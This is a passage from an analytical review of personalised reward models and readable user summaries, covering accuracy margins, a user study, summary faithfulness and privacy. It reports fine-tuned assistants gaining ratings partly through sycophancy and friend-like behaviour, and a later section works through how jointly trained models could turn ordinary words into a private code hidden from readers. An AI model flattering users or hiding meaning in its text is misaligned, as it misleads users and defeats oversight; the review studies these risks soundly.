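For known users, PLUS is 3.1 points ahead of the single model and 1.1 points ahead of DPL, which has no information about the user. With about 1,000 test pairs, chance alone can move one accuracy figure by 3 points in either direction. The margin of error for the difference between two models depends on how often only one of them is right. If that happens on 30% of pairs, the margin is about 3.4 points. Nam and colleagues give no confidence intervals for PRISM, but by this estimate the lead over the single model is borderline and the lead over DPL could easily be chance.

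For new users, the order reverses, with PLUS 3.2 points below the single model and 5.6 below DPL, which has the highest accuracy. Nam and colleagues don't state how many pairs this test used. If there were about 900, the gap between PLUS and the single model could be due to chance, but the gap between PLUS and DPL probably isn't. PLUS led the single model by 3.1 points on known users, so its relative position fell by 6.3 points on new ones. Under the same assumptions, that change has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the advantage on known users probably doesn't carry over to new ones. The margins of error are somewhat wider if several test pairs come from the same person.

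Nam and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small for the variety of preferences it contains, and that models without personalisation did well by predicting what the majority would choose. This could explain why the personalised models did badly, but not why the single model was more accurate on new users than on known ones, since that model treats both groups alike. The new users' pairs may have been easier, or the difference may be chance, so comparing methods on the same group of users is safer than comparing one method across the two groups.

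Training the summariser raised accuracy by 1.6 points for known users and lowered it by 2.6 points for new ones. Neither change is reliable by itself, but both would be expected if joint training had overfitted to the 1,000 people in the training data. The untrained summariser could not have overfitted to them, although the reward model used with it could have.

The survey answers didn't help much either, even though they came directly from the users. Participants had scored eight qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety, from 0 to 100. Two of the three users whose scores appear in the paper gave the maximum to at least five of the eight. Scores like these give a reward model little help in predicting which of two answers a person will choose. Unlike the oracles for simulated users, the survey model therefore doesn't show how accurate a well-informed system could be.

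### Giving the summaries to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

The same summaries looked more useful when given to larger models. Nam and colleagues showed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a PRISM conversation with two possible answers and asked which answer the user would prefer. The table gives the percentage accuracy with and without a PLUS summary.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
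|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, conversations about values | 65.7 | 77.25 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Known users, controversial subjects | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| New users | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.35 | 74.35 |

With the summaries, GPT-4o made 19 more correct predictions for the 308 new users, while GPT-4.1 made no more than it did without them. GPT-4.1 with no information about the user was also more accurate than GPT-4o with a summary.

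So the summaries may have helped GPT-4o partly by describing what most people like. One PLUS summary, for example, describes a user who prefers detailed, balanced answers and avoids definitive statements when there is uncertainty. Many people would want that in a conversation about abortion or religion. Without a summary, GPT-4o's accuracy on controversial subjects was close to chance, so such general advice could have helped it a lot, while GPT-4.1 may not have needed it. An easy check would be to give GPT-4o a different user's summary. If its accuracy rose just as much, the benefit wouldn't be personal. Nam and colleagues don't report this comparison.

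GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also wrote new answers for unseen users, with and without the summary. Answers written with the summary won 72% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4.1. The main text describes two prompts for each of the 308 users, or 616 in total, but the appendix gives 906. The discrepancy matters little, because sampling error would be at most about 4 points with either count.

The judge is a bigger problem, because it was a reward model trained to use people's survey answers, and a model of this kind predicted new users' actual choices only 62.3% of the time. Even if every user preferred the personalised answer, a judge with that accuracy would choose it in only 62.3% of comparisons, which is less than the 72% win rate. Either the judge was more accurate on these answers than on PRISM's, or it gave the personalised answers higher scores for something users may not care about.

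Some personalised answers mentioned the user's preferences directly. One referred to "the importance you place on safety", and safety is one of the qualities in the survey. A reward model that receives a high safety score could favour such a phrase even if the user found it irritating. The win rates show that the summaries changed the answers in a direction the judge rewarded, but they are weak evidence that users would like the result. Newer, stronger models have since superseded GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and they may gain less from the summaries, since GPT-4.1 gained nothing from them when predicting new users' choices.

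### Other tests with new users

Methods that fit a few weights to each new user's choices, such as LoRe (Bose et al.) and MRM (Cai et al.), have done better. LoRe, for example, beat a single reward model by ten points on new PRISM users.

LoRe's results may differ from those of PLUS partly because the two methods start from different models. LoRe uses the output of a pretrained reward model, which can already score answers, so it only has to learn how people's preferences vary. PLUS started its reward model from a small general language model, which had to learn from 20,000 pairs both how to score answers and how to use a summary. The PRISM result therefore doesn't show that new users are unpredictable or that summaries can't work for them. A direct test would start PLUS from the same pretrained reward model as LoRe.

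Ma and colleagues examined how reward models use a new user's history. Their benchmark, Personalized RewardBench, has one question per user, and the system retrieves ten relevant items from that person's past questions and accounts of what they wanted. Without this history, the best frontier model scored below 76%. Simply adding the history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate, because they had learned to score an answer to one question and had seen nothing like the extra material in training.

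Ma and colleagues then trained a planner, a language model that reads the user's history and the new question and lists what the user would want the answer to cover. With this list, reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than without any history. With the user's true criteria, their accuracy was almost perfect. The main difficulty was therefore working out what the user wanted rather than recognising an answer that provided it.

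This supports the idea of converting a history into a short text before scoring answers. But the planner had an easier task. It learned from examples of correct criteria and wrote a new list for each question, and a PLUS summariser does neither.

The same benchmark includes SynthesizeMe, a 2025 method that prompts a language model to write a persona for each user. Averaged over all the questions, it scored about 60.3%, one point above an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that Ma and colleagues trained for comparison. VPL reached about 65%. This is a poor test of SynthesizeMe, because Ma and colleagues had to adapt it to a dataset with one question per user, and their main comparison generally withheld user profiles. Users also never chose between the two answers to a question, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote both.

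Even a reliable gain in accuracy on PRISM might not produce a better assistant. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their accuracy on a test derived from PRISM, then by the quality of the answers they helped a small language model produce. The rank correlation between the two was 0.09 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.14 when it guided reinforcement learning. These correlations are very rough because they come from only six models, and another language model judged the answers. Still, the results are a reason to ask users directly.

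### When the users do the judging

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants, born in 52 countries, to compare four assistants:

- the original Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after population-level fine-tuning, which used DPO on everyone's PRISM choices together
- the same model after personalised fine-tuning, which used P-RLHF to learn a vector for each participant as well
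- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received a description of the participant in its prompt

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to be described either by demographic details alone or by those details plus a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's PRISM data.

The participants didn't know which assistant was which. In each of four conversations, they wrote an opening message, saw an answer from each of the four assistants and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes. Afterwards, they ranked the assistants, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. Three of the conversations had the same themes as in PRISM, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing.

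This test involved known users, because the personalised model had been trained on their own PRISM choices. It was still demanding, since the participants had new conversations almost two years after they supplied that data.

| Measure | Personalised fine-tuning | Population-level fine-tuning | Original model | Description in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
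| Chance of ranking above the original model | 59% | 58% | – | 43% |
| Rating, compared with the original model | +5.8 points | +4.3 points | – | −3.6 points |
| Weekly price, compared with the original model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the original, including on the theme absent from the training data. But population-level fine-tuning accounts for three quarters of the rating gain. In the final rankings, the personalised model beat the population-level one 51% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 53%.

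The extra benefit of personalising may be even smaller than the ratings suggest. Technical errors affected about 7% of conversations, and the population-level model had more errors of the main kind than the other models. The personalised model's rating is 4.0 points higher than the population-level model's before adjusting for errors, 1.5 points higher in the main analysis, which adjusts for them, and 0.7 points higher when the researchers dropped every trial with an error. Its lead in first-answer choices is steadier, at about three percentage points in trials without errors, but it is not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

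Population-level training may do well partly because a model can infer something about a person from the question they ask. If people who ask about religion tend to like one style of answer and people who ask about careers another, a single model can learn to match its style to the topic. Kirk and colleagues point out that returning participants may also have brought up the same subjects as before, in which case the population-level model would suit them without a user vector.

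### Why descriptions in the prompt did badly

In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants preferred the original model to one given a description of them. This contrasts with the 72% win rate for GPT-4o with PLUS summaries, but Kirk and colleagues used a different judge and smaller models, and did not train their summariser to predict choices. They also caution that prompting probably works better on frontier models.

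Answer length explains much of the result. All four assistants were told to write about 50 words, but their first answers averaged 262 characters with a description in the prompt, 306 for the original model and 355 after fine-tuning. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 57%. After adjusting for length, there was no longer a clear penalty in the choices and rankings for putting the description in the prompt. Personalised fine-tuning kept a significant advantage over the original model, while the benefit of population-level fine-tuning shrank more.

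The study doesn't settle whether the GPT-4o profiles were better than demographic details alone. A footnote gives average ratings of 59 for the profiles and 52 for demographics, but the difference is only about one point in the statistical model, which adjusts for model size and errors. The 70-billion-parameter language model scored six points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one.

### What people rewarded

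Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the assistants' answers from 1 to 10 on four traits. The table shows how fine-tuned models differed from the others, and how ratings changed with each extra point on a trait, with answer length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Change in rating per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) | +0.50 | +2.3 |
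| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of what each trait contributed. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 rating points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. Participants may have liked the fine-tuned models mainly because the models gave concrete answers, and partly because they were flattering and friendly. These correlations don't prove that any trait caused higher ratings, but they show that even real users can prefer traits whose long-term effects may be harmful.

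All three rewarded traits had broad appeal, so a model can learn them without knowing who is asking. This may be another reason the benefit of individual vectors was so small.

### Why simulated users can't settle the question

Researchers often test personalisation by asking a language model to play the user, as Li and colleagues did when they compared user vectors with text descriptions on PRISM. Kirk and colleagues checked this practice by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. The model received the person's demographics, written preferences for AI and description of their values. In one version it ranked the participant's real conversations, and in another it held its own conversations first.

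The simulated users predicted averages well. Each assistant's strength in their overall rankings correlated almost perfectly with its strength in the human rankings. But when the simulated users ranked the real conversations, they reversed the order of the two fine-tuned models, and comparing those two models shows whether individual personalisation helps.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. They picked the participant's favourite assistant 40% of the time when ranking real conversations and 32% when ranking their own, where guessing would give 25%. Participants weren't perfectly consistent either, as their ratings and rankings of the same four conversations had the same favourite 69% of the time. Across all pairs of assistants, ignoring ties, a person's two orders agreed about 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the simulated user that ranked the real conversations.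 The 78% is a rough guide to how accurately choices like these could be predicted. Predictions from old conversations would probably fall short of it, because the participants made their two judgements within minutes of each other.

The simulated users also introduced biases. After holding their own conversations, they ranked the first assistant in the list best 45% of the time and the last one only 7%, although the order was random. Real participants slightly preferred the last position. The simulated users wrote polished, agreeable messages and often chose general policy questions such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. GPT-4o is an older model and the researchers gave it simple instructions, so better simulations may be possible. Still, a personalised system that wins by a few points with simulated users could easily lose with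 the people they represent.

### How much room there is for personalising

The tests on simulated users mostly left out pairs on which everyone agreed. Real people often agree, and personalising a reward model can help only where they don't. The model also has to infer each person's taste from imperfect evidence.

A simple calculation shows how small the gain can become. Suppose people agree on 70% of pairs and split evenly into two groups on the other 30%, where a single model is right half the time. Suppose also that the reward model can tell which group would like an answer with 62% accuracy. If it takes a majority vote over three past choices on disputed pairs, it identifies a new user's group 68% of the time. Its accuracy on a new disputed pair is then

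0.68 × 0.62 + 0.32 × 0.38 = 54%

This is 4 points better than guessing, but it adds only 1.3 points to overall accuracy. If the extra text makes the model 2 points less accurate on the pairs where people agree, that gain disappears.

With 21 past choices instead of three, the model would identify the group about 87% of the time and the overall gain would double to about 2.7 points. On PRISM, PLUS had about 20 training pairs from each known user but only three examples from each new one. Nam and colleagues could measure the effect of this difference by giving the summariser more of a new user's past choices and checking whether PLUS overtakes the single model, and after how many choices.

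## Does a readable summary show what the system has learned about a user?

PLUS was less accurate than a single reward model for new PRISM users, but Nam and colleagues also value its summaries because people can read them. They suggest that the text could show users which parts of their past conversations the reward model prioritises, which a vector can't do. However, a readable summary doesn't necessarily give users this information.

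### Four properties that can come apart

A summary is fluent if it is easy to read, and true if it describes the user correctly. It is sufficient if it contains enough to predict the user's choices, and faithful if the reward model uses its words as a reader would expect. PLUS directly rewards only sufficiency, although its KL penalty helps keep the text fluent.

If a user prefers answers about cats, the summary "Enjoys friendly, playful pets" is fluent and probably true, but it isn't sufficient to predict the user's choices because it doesn't name the animal. "Breeds cats for a living" would help the reward model predict those choices a great deal, even if it were false.

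A summary can also be true and sufficient without being faithful. Suppose the summariser always names the preferred animal first, as in "wants information about cats, not dogs", and the reward model has learned to favour whichever animal comes first. Its predictions are correct, so an accuracy test would not detect the problem. But if the user rewrites the sentence as "not interested in dogs, prefers cats", the reward model will start to favour answers about dogs.

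In PLUS, the reward model receives the summary but not the user's history, so it can't rely on anything in that history that the summary leaves out. Its only other information about the user is whatever the new prompt reveals. The user still can't tell how the reward model interprets the summary's words, and training the summariser and reward model together can change that interpretation.

### What the PLUS summaries contain

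The Pets summaries are the clearest examples because readers know what they should contain. The trained summary named cats, but some untrained ones described only style or general traits. One described an interest in pets that vary in behaviour or communication, such as their vocal range or hunting habits. Nam and colleagues report that this summary led to wrong predictions when new answers mentioned other traits of dogs. It had apparently presented the subjects of three past choices as the reason for them.

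A reader can spot this mistake only by knowing that the dataset is about cats and dogs. With a real person, nobody knows in advance which trait matters, and a summary about the wrong trait can look as sensible as one about the right trait.

For PRISM, Nam and colleagues print the summaries of three new users beside their survey scores, out of 100, and one of their choices.

| Survey answers | PLUS summary, in brief | Answer the user rejected |
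|---|---|---|
| Five qualities at 100, diversity lowest at 71 | Balance of detail and brevity, clear explanations, varying perspectives | Suggested that anyone who finds a large age gap odd is emotionally immature |
| Six qualities at 100, fluency lowest at 87 | Detail and context, neutrality, diverse perspectives, some conciseness | Declined to compare the importance of the genders |
| Factuality at 100, values at 29, personalisation at 21 | Detailed explanations, credible sources, facts over unsupported opinions | Called anti-abortion policy a medical practice, not a religious doctrine |

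The first two summaries could be swapped without either looking wrong. Both describe a user who wants detail as well as conciseness, so they give little guidance on length. The third is more distinctive and matches that user's highest survey score. It also includes charity comparisons and architectural advice, probably because these came up in past conversations, although the summariser's prompt included an instruction not to focus on particular topics.

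Nam and colleagues present the examples as evidence that a summary can help where survey answers alone may not. But the rejected answers were rude, evasive or confused. Most people would probably have rejected them too, so the examples don't show that the summaries contain anything specific to the user.

The summaries and surveys also differ in places. The first summary mentions varying perspectives, but that user gave diversity the lowest of their eight survey scores. The summary may still be right, because people's choices may not match how they describe themselves. Nam and colleagues suggest inviting users to reflect on such differences.

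### How much information survives in text

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much predictive information a text description keeps. One language model wrote a "value profile" from a person's past ratings, and a second model learned to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. They trained the second model again with the past ratings themselves, and again with no information about the person. The share of information that the profile keeps is then

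(loss with no information − loss with the profile) / (loss with no information − loss with the past ratings)

For example, if the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the past ratings and 0.86 with the profile, the profile achieves 0.14 / 0.20, or 70%, of the reduction in loss that the past ratings achieve.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% on each of four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. In the moral judgements dataset, the "raters" were abstract values, rights and duties instead of people. On the toxic language dataset, profiles from two smaller models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, gave no significant benefit. The study also included PRISM, but its ratings, about 8,000 in total, were too few for a reliable estimate.

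The profiles were more predictive than demographic details on every dataset where the two could be compared, except the one on political opinions. Predictions were generally best when the predictor had both, so the demographic details contained useful information that the profiles lacked.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones, assigning each person to whichever shared profile best predicted their past ratings. With eight shared profiles, predictions were about as good as with individual profiles on the political and toxicity data, but clearly worse on the other two large datasets. So a summary that would fit many people can still be useful, but it shows the user which group the system has put them in and may contain little about them as an individual.

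### What people think of their own profiles

People can judge whether a profile is true more easily than whether it is sufficient or faithful. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate 17 descriptions of musical taste each. Three language models had written 12 of these from the employee's own listening, and the other five described colleagues. Employees generally rated their own profiles higher, so they could recognise themselves to some extent.

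Higher profile ratings were only weakly associated with better recommendations, and for one of the three models there was no clear association. Ratings depended more on which language model wrote the profile than on how many months of listening it used. For one person, three profiles based on the same 15 tracks received ratings of 7, 4 and 4 out of 7. Some participants complained about invented track names or missing genres such as reggae. One noticed more inventions in longer, more detailed descriptions, so adding detail to make a profile feel more personal may also make it less accurate.

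*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of people on a video platform. Over 80% said that a generated label closely matched a group of videos they had watched, but only 71% said they were strongly interested in watching more on that topic. A description can therefore accurately reflect what someone has watched without predicting what they want to watch next.

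A system can draw broader conclusions about a person from conversations than from a list of songs or videos. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws conclusions about people from their ChatGPT histories. Eighteen users rated 215 of these conclusions and judged 77% of them accurate. The participants had picked half of the conclusions because they stood out, and the tool had selected the rest as potentially sensitive, so the figure may not apply to a typical conclusion.

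Another 10% were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case the tool treated details in a pasted job advertisement as facts about the applicant. In another it recorded a single request as a habit. A summariser with only three past examples could easily make the same mistake. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes a user whom the AI treated as introverted in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. The user said explicit corrections could help.

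These studies show that people can find mistakes in a description of themselves, and that a description they recognise themselves in isn't necessarily the one that predicts best. None of the studies tested the summaries of a personalised reward model.

### How to test whether a summary is faithful

Testing faithfulness means changing the summary, or who receives it, and checking the effect on predictions.

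| Test | Result to expect from a faithful summary |
|---|---|
| Change one statement, such as "detailed" to "brief" | Scores move towards shorter answers and otherwise change little |
| Paraphrase the whole summary | Scores stay about the same |
| Replace it with another user's summary | Accuracy falls if the two users have different preferences |
| Ask a person to predict choices from it | The person does better with the summary than without it |

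No single test is enough to establish that a summary shows what the system has learned. If the summariser used "blue" as a code for people who value honesty, swapping summaries between users would lower accuracy, as it should for an informative summary, but a person could not predict anything from the word. A person might also predict well from a summary by using a different sentence from the one the reward model relies on. Only changing individual statements would reveal that difference.

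Nam and colleagues don't report any of these tests for PLUS. Swapping summaries between users would take little compute, and the result is easy to predict for UltraFeedback-P2, a dataset with two types of user who disagree on every pair. PLUS was right on 69% of pairs there, so accuracy should fall to about 31% if each user received a summary from the opposite type. A much smaller fall would mean that some of the accuracy came from something other than the user's type.

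There is some indirect evidence that PLUS summaries are faithful. After training only on cats and dogs, PLUS was about 94% accurate on birds and rabbits. The reward model could not have learned a special meaning for "birds" during training, so it must have relied largely on the ordinary one. The result is less informative about words like "balanced" or "concise", which are vaguer and could have acquired special meanings during training.

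Researchers have run some of the tests on other systems. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes text profiles that Spotify generates for millions of listeners. In the paper's swap test, a language model ranked five tracks, one of which the user later played. The score was the average of 1 divided by that track's rank, so a random order would score about 0.46.

| What the language model received | Score |
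|---|---|
| No profile | 0.656 |
| The user's own profile | 0.776 |
| Another user's profile | 0.477 |

The wrong profile reduced the score almost to chance, so the profiles clearly contained information about individuals.

Fazelnia and colleagues also tested edits to profiles, using an embedding model that matches profiles to tracks. After they added requests such as "more jazz", the share of the top 20 recommendations that fitted the request rose from 56% to 74%. But adding "no electronic music" moved recommendations towards electronic music, because the embedding captured the topic but did not capture the negation.

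A reward model built on a language model may handle negation better than an embedding model, but this is still worth testing in PLUS, whose trained Pets summary included an instruction to exclude dogs. If the reward model responds to the mention of dogs but not to the negation, a user's correction could have the opposite of its intended effect.

For each question, Sorensen and colleagues picked the two profiles that produced the most different predictions, then asked Gemini, much as one might ask a person, to match each profile to its prediction. Gemini was right 90% to 96% of the time on five datasets and 80% of the time on PRISM, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor evidently responded to the profiles in a broadly sensible way.

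But choosing the most different predictions made the task easier, and Gemini belongs to the same family of models that wrote the profiles. Sorensen and colleagues left it to future work to study how well people feel represented. They also froze the model that wrote the profiles, partly to keep the text understandable, whereas PLUS trains its summariser, so their result may not hold for PLUS.

The text reward in Tan and colleagues' BLUE is a related check. But the same model writes the profile and picks the next purchase, so the reward doesn't show that a person could make the prediction too. Neither Spotify nor Sorensen and colleagues tested paraphrases or asked people to predict choices.

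### What users can change

Nam and colleagues propose showing users their summaries and letting them edit or remove information, but they didn't test this. The effect of an edit would depend on how developers use the reward model. If they use it to pick the best of several candidate answers, an edit can affect the next reply. If they have already used its scores to train the assistant, an edit changes nothing until they train it again, unless the assistant also receives the summary in its prompt.

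The system also needs a rule for handling corrections when it writes a new summary, because a summary based on the same history could repeat the mistake the user just corrected. Spotify listeners submit a note rather than editing their profiles directly. The note passes through relevance and safety filters, and Spotify uses it the next time it generates the profile. Spotify keeps the note separate from listening data so the language model can distinguish what the listener asked for from what it inferred. In Fazelnia and colleagues' tests, adding a request to the existing profile moved recommendations closer to the request than regenerating the profile did.

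Users may want some edits that lower measured accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could use profiles to consider which values they endorse. Someone who has usually chosen flattering answers might edit their summary to ask for blunt ones. The edited summary would then predict their old choices less accurately.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already offer a simpler form of control through memory, which stores information from past conversations for use in later ones. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI lets ChatGPT users review, update and delete memories. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may also save useful details without being asked.

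Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memories from the donated histories of 80 ChatGPT users. Only 4% followed an explicit request, such as "remember" or "note that". They judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had said. This suggests that most of the memories are accurate, but it doesn't show how much each one affects later answers.

An assistant can use memory text as context when it writes a reply, but a reward model doesn't necessarily receive that text. Deleting a memory may change the next conversation without changing any reward score, so a memory page isn't evidence that a company lets users edit the preferences it trains on.

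Users also have to know that there is something to correct. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a set of interviews about disability and AI assistants, one participant said they didn't really notice when the assistant saved something. Five participants discussed having a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer came from. Six discussed separate memories for separate contexts, which a single summary of a person can't provide.

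### Readable to whom?

A readable summary lets a user, or a developer acting for them, find and remove a sensitive detail, which nobody can do by looking at a list of 512 numbers. But anyone else who obtains the summary can read it too. PLUS summaries are portable enough for GPT-4o to use, so an advertiser could also use them.

In Monteiro and colleagues' study, participants' comfort with the system's conclusions about them depended heavily on who used those conclusions. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that could act on the user's behalf. Even among the 166 accurate conclusions, participants considered 23 not useful for the system to know and were uncomfortable with 15. One accurate but unwelcome conclusion came from a conversation about legal records and concerned gender identity.

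A summary can therefore reveal more than any single message did. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training, but a model can still infer a deleted diagnosis from questions about medication. Developers would need to check the finished summary as well as its source. Spotify's system monitors profiles for inferences about protected characteristics, for personal information and for what Fazelnia and colleagues call "emotional overreach".

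Telling a system not to store such details may not prevent it from doing so. OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT shouldn't proactively remember sensitive information, such as details about health, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories stored for 35% of participants. They also classed 52% of all memories as psychological, a broad category that includes goals and preferences as well as emotions. One memory recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on legally defined personal data.

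Developers could also store less about each person by using shared profiles. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this might ease privacy concerns, since the system would need to record only which group a person belongs to. On their political and toxicity data, using eight groups reduced accuracy only slightly. But group membership can still be revealing. In the political data, almost everyone in one group called themselves conservative, although the model that wrote the profiles had never received their political affiliation.

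## What can go wrong when the summariser and the reward model are trained together?

Joint training accounts for most of PLUS's advantage on UltraFeedback-P2, where simulated users value either helpfulness or honesty. Nam and colleagues measured its contribution by training only one of the two models and keeping the other fixed. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Summariser | Reward model | P2 | P4 |
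|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, trained | 0.5B, fixed | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| 3B, trained | 3B, fixed | 42.2 | 53.5 |
| 3B, fixed | 0.5B, trained | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| 3B, fixed | 3B, trained | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o, fixed | 3B, trained | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 3B, trained | 0.5B, trained | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| 3B, trained | 3B, trained | 69.9 | 62.5 |

On P2, training both models adds about ten points, and GPT-4o's summaries don't work as well. On P4, where users' priorities vary more, PLUS is less than two points ahead of GPT-4o's summaries with a reward model of the same size. With 2,000 test pairs, that gap could be due to chance.

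The results with a fixed reward model are close to chance or worse, presumably because that model had never learned from people's choices. It would be more useful to train a reward model on ordinary summaries, freeze it, and then train the summariser against it, but Nam and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their ablation shows that on P2 both models need training, but it doesn't show that they need to be trained simultaneously, which is where several of the risks come from.

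### Moving targets, familiar users and longer summaries

A summary's reward depends on the current reward model. Suppose a summary earns −0.60 in one round, and the reward model then changes so that the same summary, for the same user and answers, earns −0.75. PPO's critic still predicts −0.60, so PPO penalises the summary for a drop caused by the reward model. Nam and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning with several agents that all change at once, and warn that training may be sensitive to settings such as learning rates.

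Progress is also hard to measure because the reward model keeps changing. If it gets better at recognising answers that everybody prefers, the reward rises for every summary, including useless ones. Developers could check for this by scoring the earliest summaries with the final reward model. If those summaries score as well as the latest ones, the summariser has learned little.

The summariser and the reward model can overfit because both learn from the same users, so neither provides an independent check on the other. Suppose the few training users who ask about architecture all happen to like long answers. The summariser can be rewarded for mentioning architecture, and the reward model can learn to favour long answers when a summary mentions it. This pattern may then give the wrong result for a new user who asks about architecture but wants a short reply. PLUS's lower accuracy on new PRISM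 users would be consistent with this explanation, although the evidence there is weak.

Summaries may also get longer, as LinkedIn's did without a length penalty, and PLUS has no such penalty. When Wu and colleagues allowed longer summaries in RLPF, the film and book recommender, predictions generally improved but automated ratings of the summaries' quality fell. Padding that distracts a frozen model lowers the reward, which limits the growth somewhat, but a jointly trained model can learn to ignore the padding.

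### How ordinary words could become a private code

The PLUS loss depends only on the probabilities that the reward model gives to people's choices. Suppose the summariser starts writing "dogs" wherever it used to write "cats", and "cats" wherever it used to write "dogs". If the reward model reverses its reading in the same way, then

new score(answer, given the swapped summary) = old score(answer, given the original summary)

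If the summariser substitutes some words for others and the reward model can undo the substitution, every choice gets the same probability as before and the loss is identical. The loss is therefore no lower when words keep their ordinary meanings than when they take on private ones.

Both models start as language models that already know what "cats" means, so a complete swap is unlikely. Vague words are more exposed. Suppose that, by accident, the summariser uses the word "balanced" for 30% of users who value honesty and 25% of users who value helpfulness, with equal numbers of each. Training could then turn the accident into a rule:

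1. Of the users whose summaries contain "balanced", 30/55 or about 55% value honesty. The reward model learns to lean slightly towards honest answers when it finds the word.
2. If it can tell which answer is more honest, it now gives a 55% chance to the choice of an honesty-valuing user with "balanced" in their summary. Compared with a 50% guess, the summary's reward is higher by log(0.545/0.5), or 0.09. For a user who values helpfulness, the same word lowers the reward by about 0.10.
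3. PPO makes "balanced" more common for honesty-valuing users and rarer for the others, which makes it a better signal for the reward model in the next round.

After enough rounds, "balanced" would mean "choose the honest answer", although a user would read it as a sensible, even flattering description.

The KL penalty would do little to stop this. If the summariser always writes "balanced" where the original model did so 30% of the time, the divergence increases by about ln(1/0.3) = 1.2. At PLUS's smaller coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.0012, far less than the 0.09 to be gained in the first round.

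For PLUS this remains a hypothesis, because Nam and colleagues report no test that would detect a private code.

### Precedents in language drift

Researchers who train pairs of agents to cooperate through language have encountered the same problem, which they call language drift. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) turned translation into a communication game between agents that had already learned natural language. When the reward measured only task success, the agents' messages could quickly move far from normal language. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) calls drift the main challenge in combining this kind of training with natural language.

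The messages can go wrong in several ways. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman had agents describe images to each other. Without a KL penalty, training on the task reward produced no grammatical sentences. With the penalty, the grammar recovered but some words were still wrong, as in "mike is sitting on the tent", where "on" did not fit the picture. The failure that corresponds to a private code is pragmatic drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes it as a gap that opens, because speaker and listener have adapted to each other, between how people interpret a message and how the speaker expects its listener to interpret it.

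A language model can detect bad grammar by giving it a low probability, but it would give a high probability to a fluent sentence with a private meaning. This may be why Lee and colleagues got the best results by combining a constraint on fluency with one that tied the words to images. User summaries have no images to check against. However, the language models in PLUS are much stronger than the agents in these studies, and may preserve ordinary meanings better.

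### POPI trains the summariser against a frozen generator

The closest direct evidence comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, a system from Amazon and a different team from the one that built PAL. POPI's summariser also learns by reinforcement learning, but its summaries go to a generator, the model that writes the answers, and not to a reward model. The loss is a version of DPO:

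loss = −log sigmoid(β × [shift(chosen) − shift(rejected)])

Here shift(answer) is log(p/q), where p is the probability that the generator gives the answer with the summary, and q is the probability that the original generator gives it without the summary. A summary gets a high reward if it raises the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's.

Developers train the summariser first, with the generator frozen. They can stop there, or freeze the summariser and train the generator on its summaries. Because only one model trains at a time, neither has to adapt to a model that is still changing.

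Chen and colleagues show that the loss splits into three parts:

loss = generator error + uncertainty without the summary − informativeness

Generator error is the gap between the generator's predictions and the best possible predictions from the summary. Informativeness is the mutual information between the summary and the user's choice, or how much the summary reduces uncertainty about that choice. Neither model can change the middle term. The same algebra applies to PLUS, with the reward model in place of the generator.

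In this example, two equally common types of user always disagree, and a summary indicates the right type 90% of the time. Without the summary, the uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.69. The table shows the loss for three models that read the summary.

| How the model reads the summary | Error | Informativeness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Ignores it | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| With the two types swapped | 1.76 | 0.37 | 2.08 |

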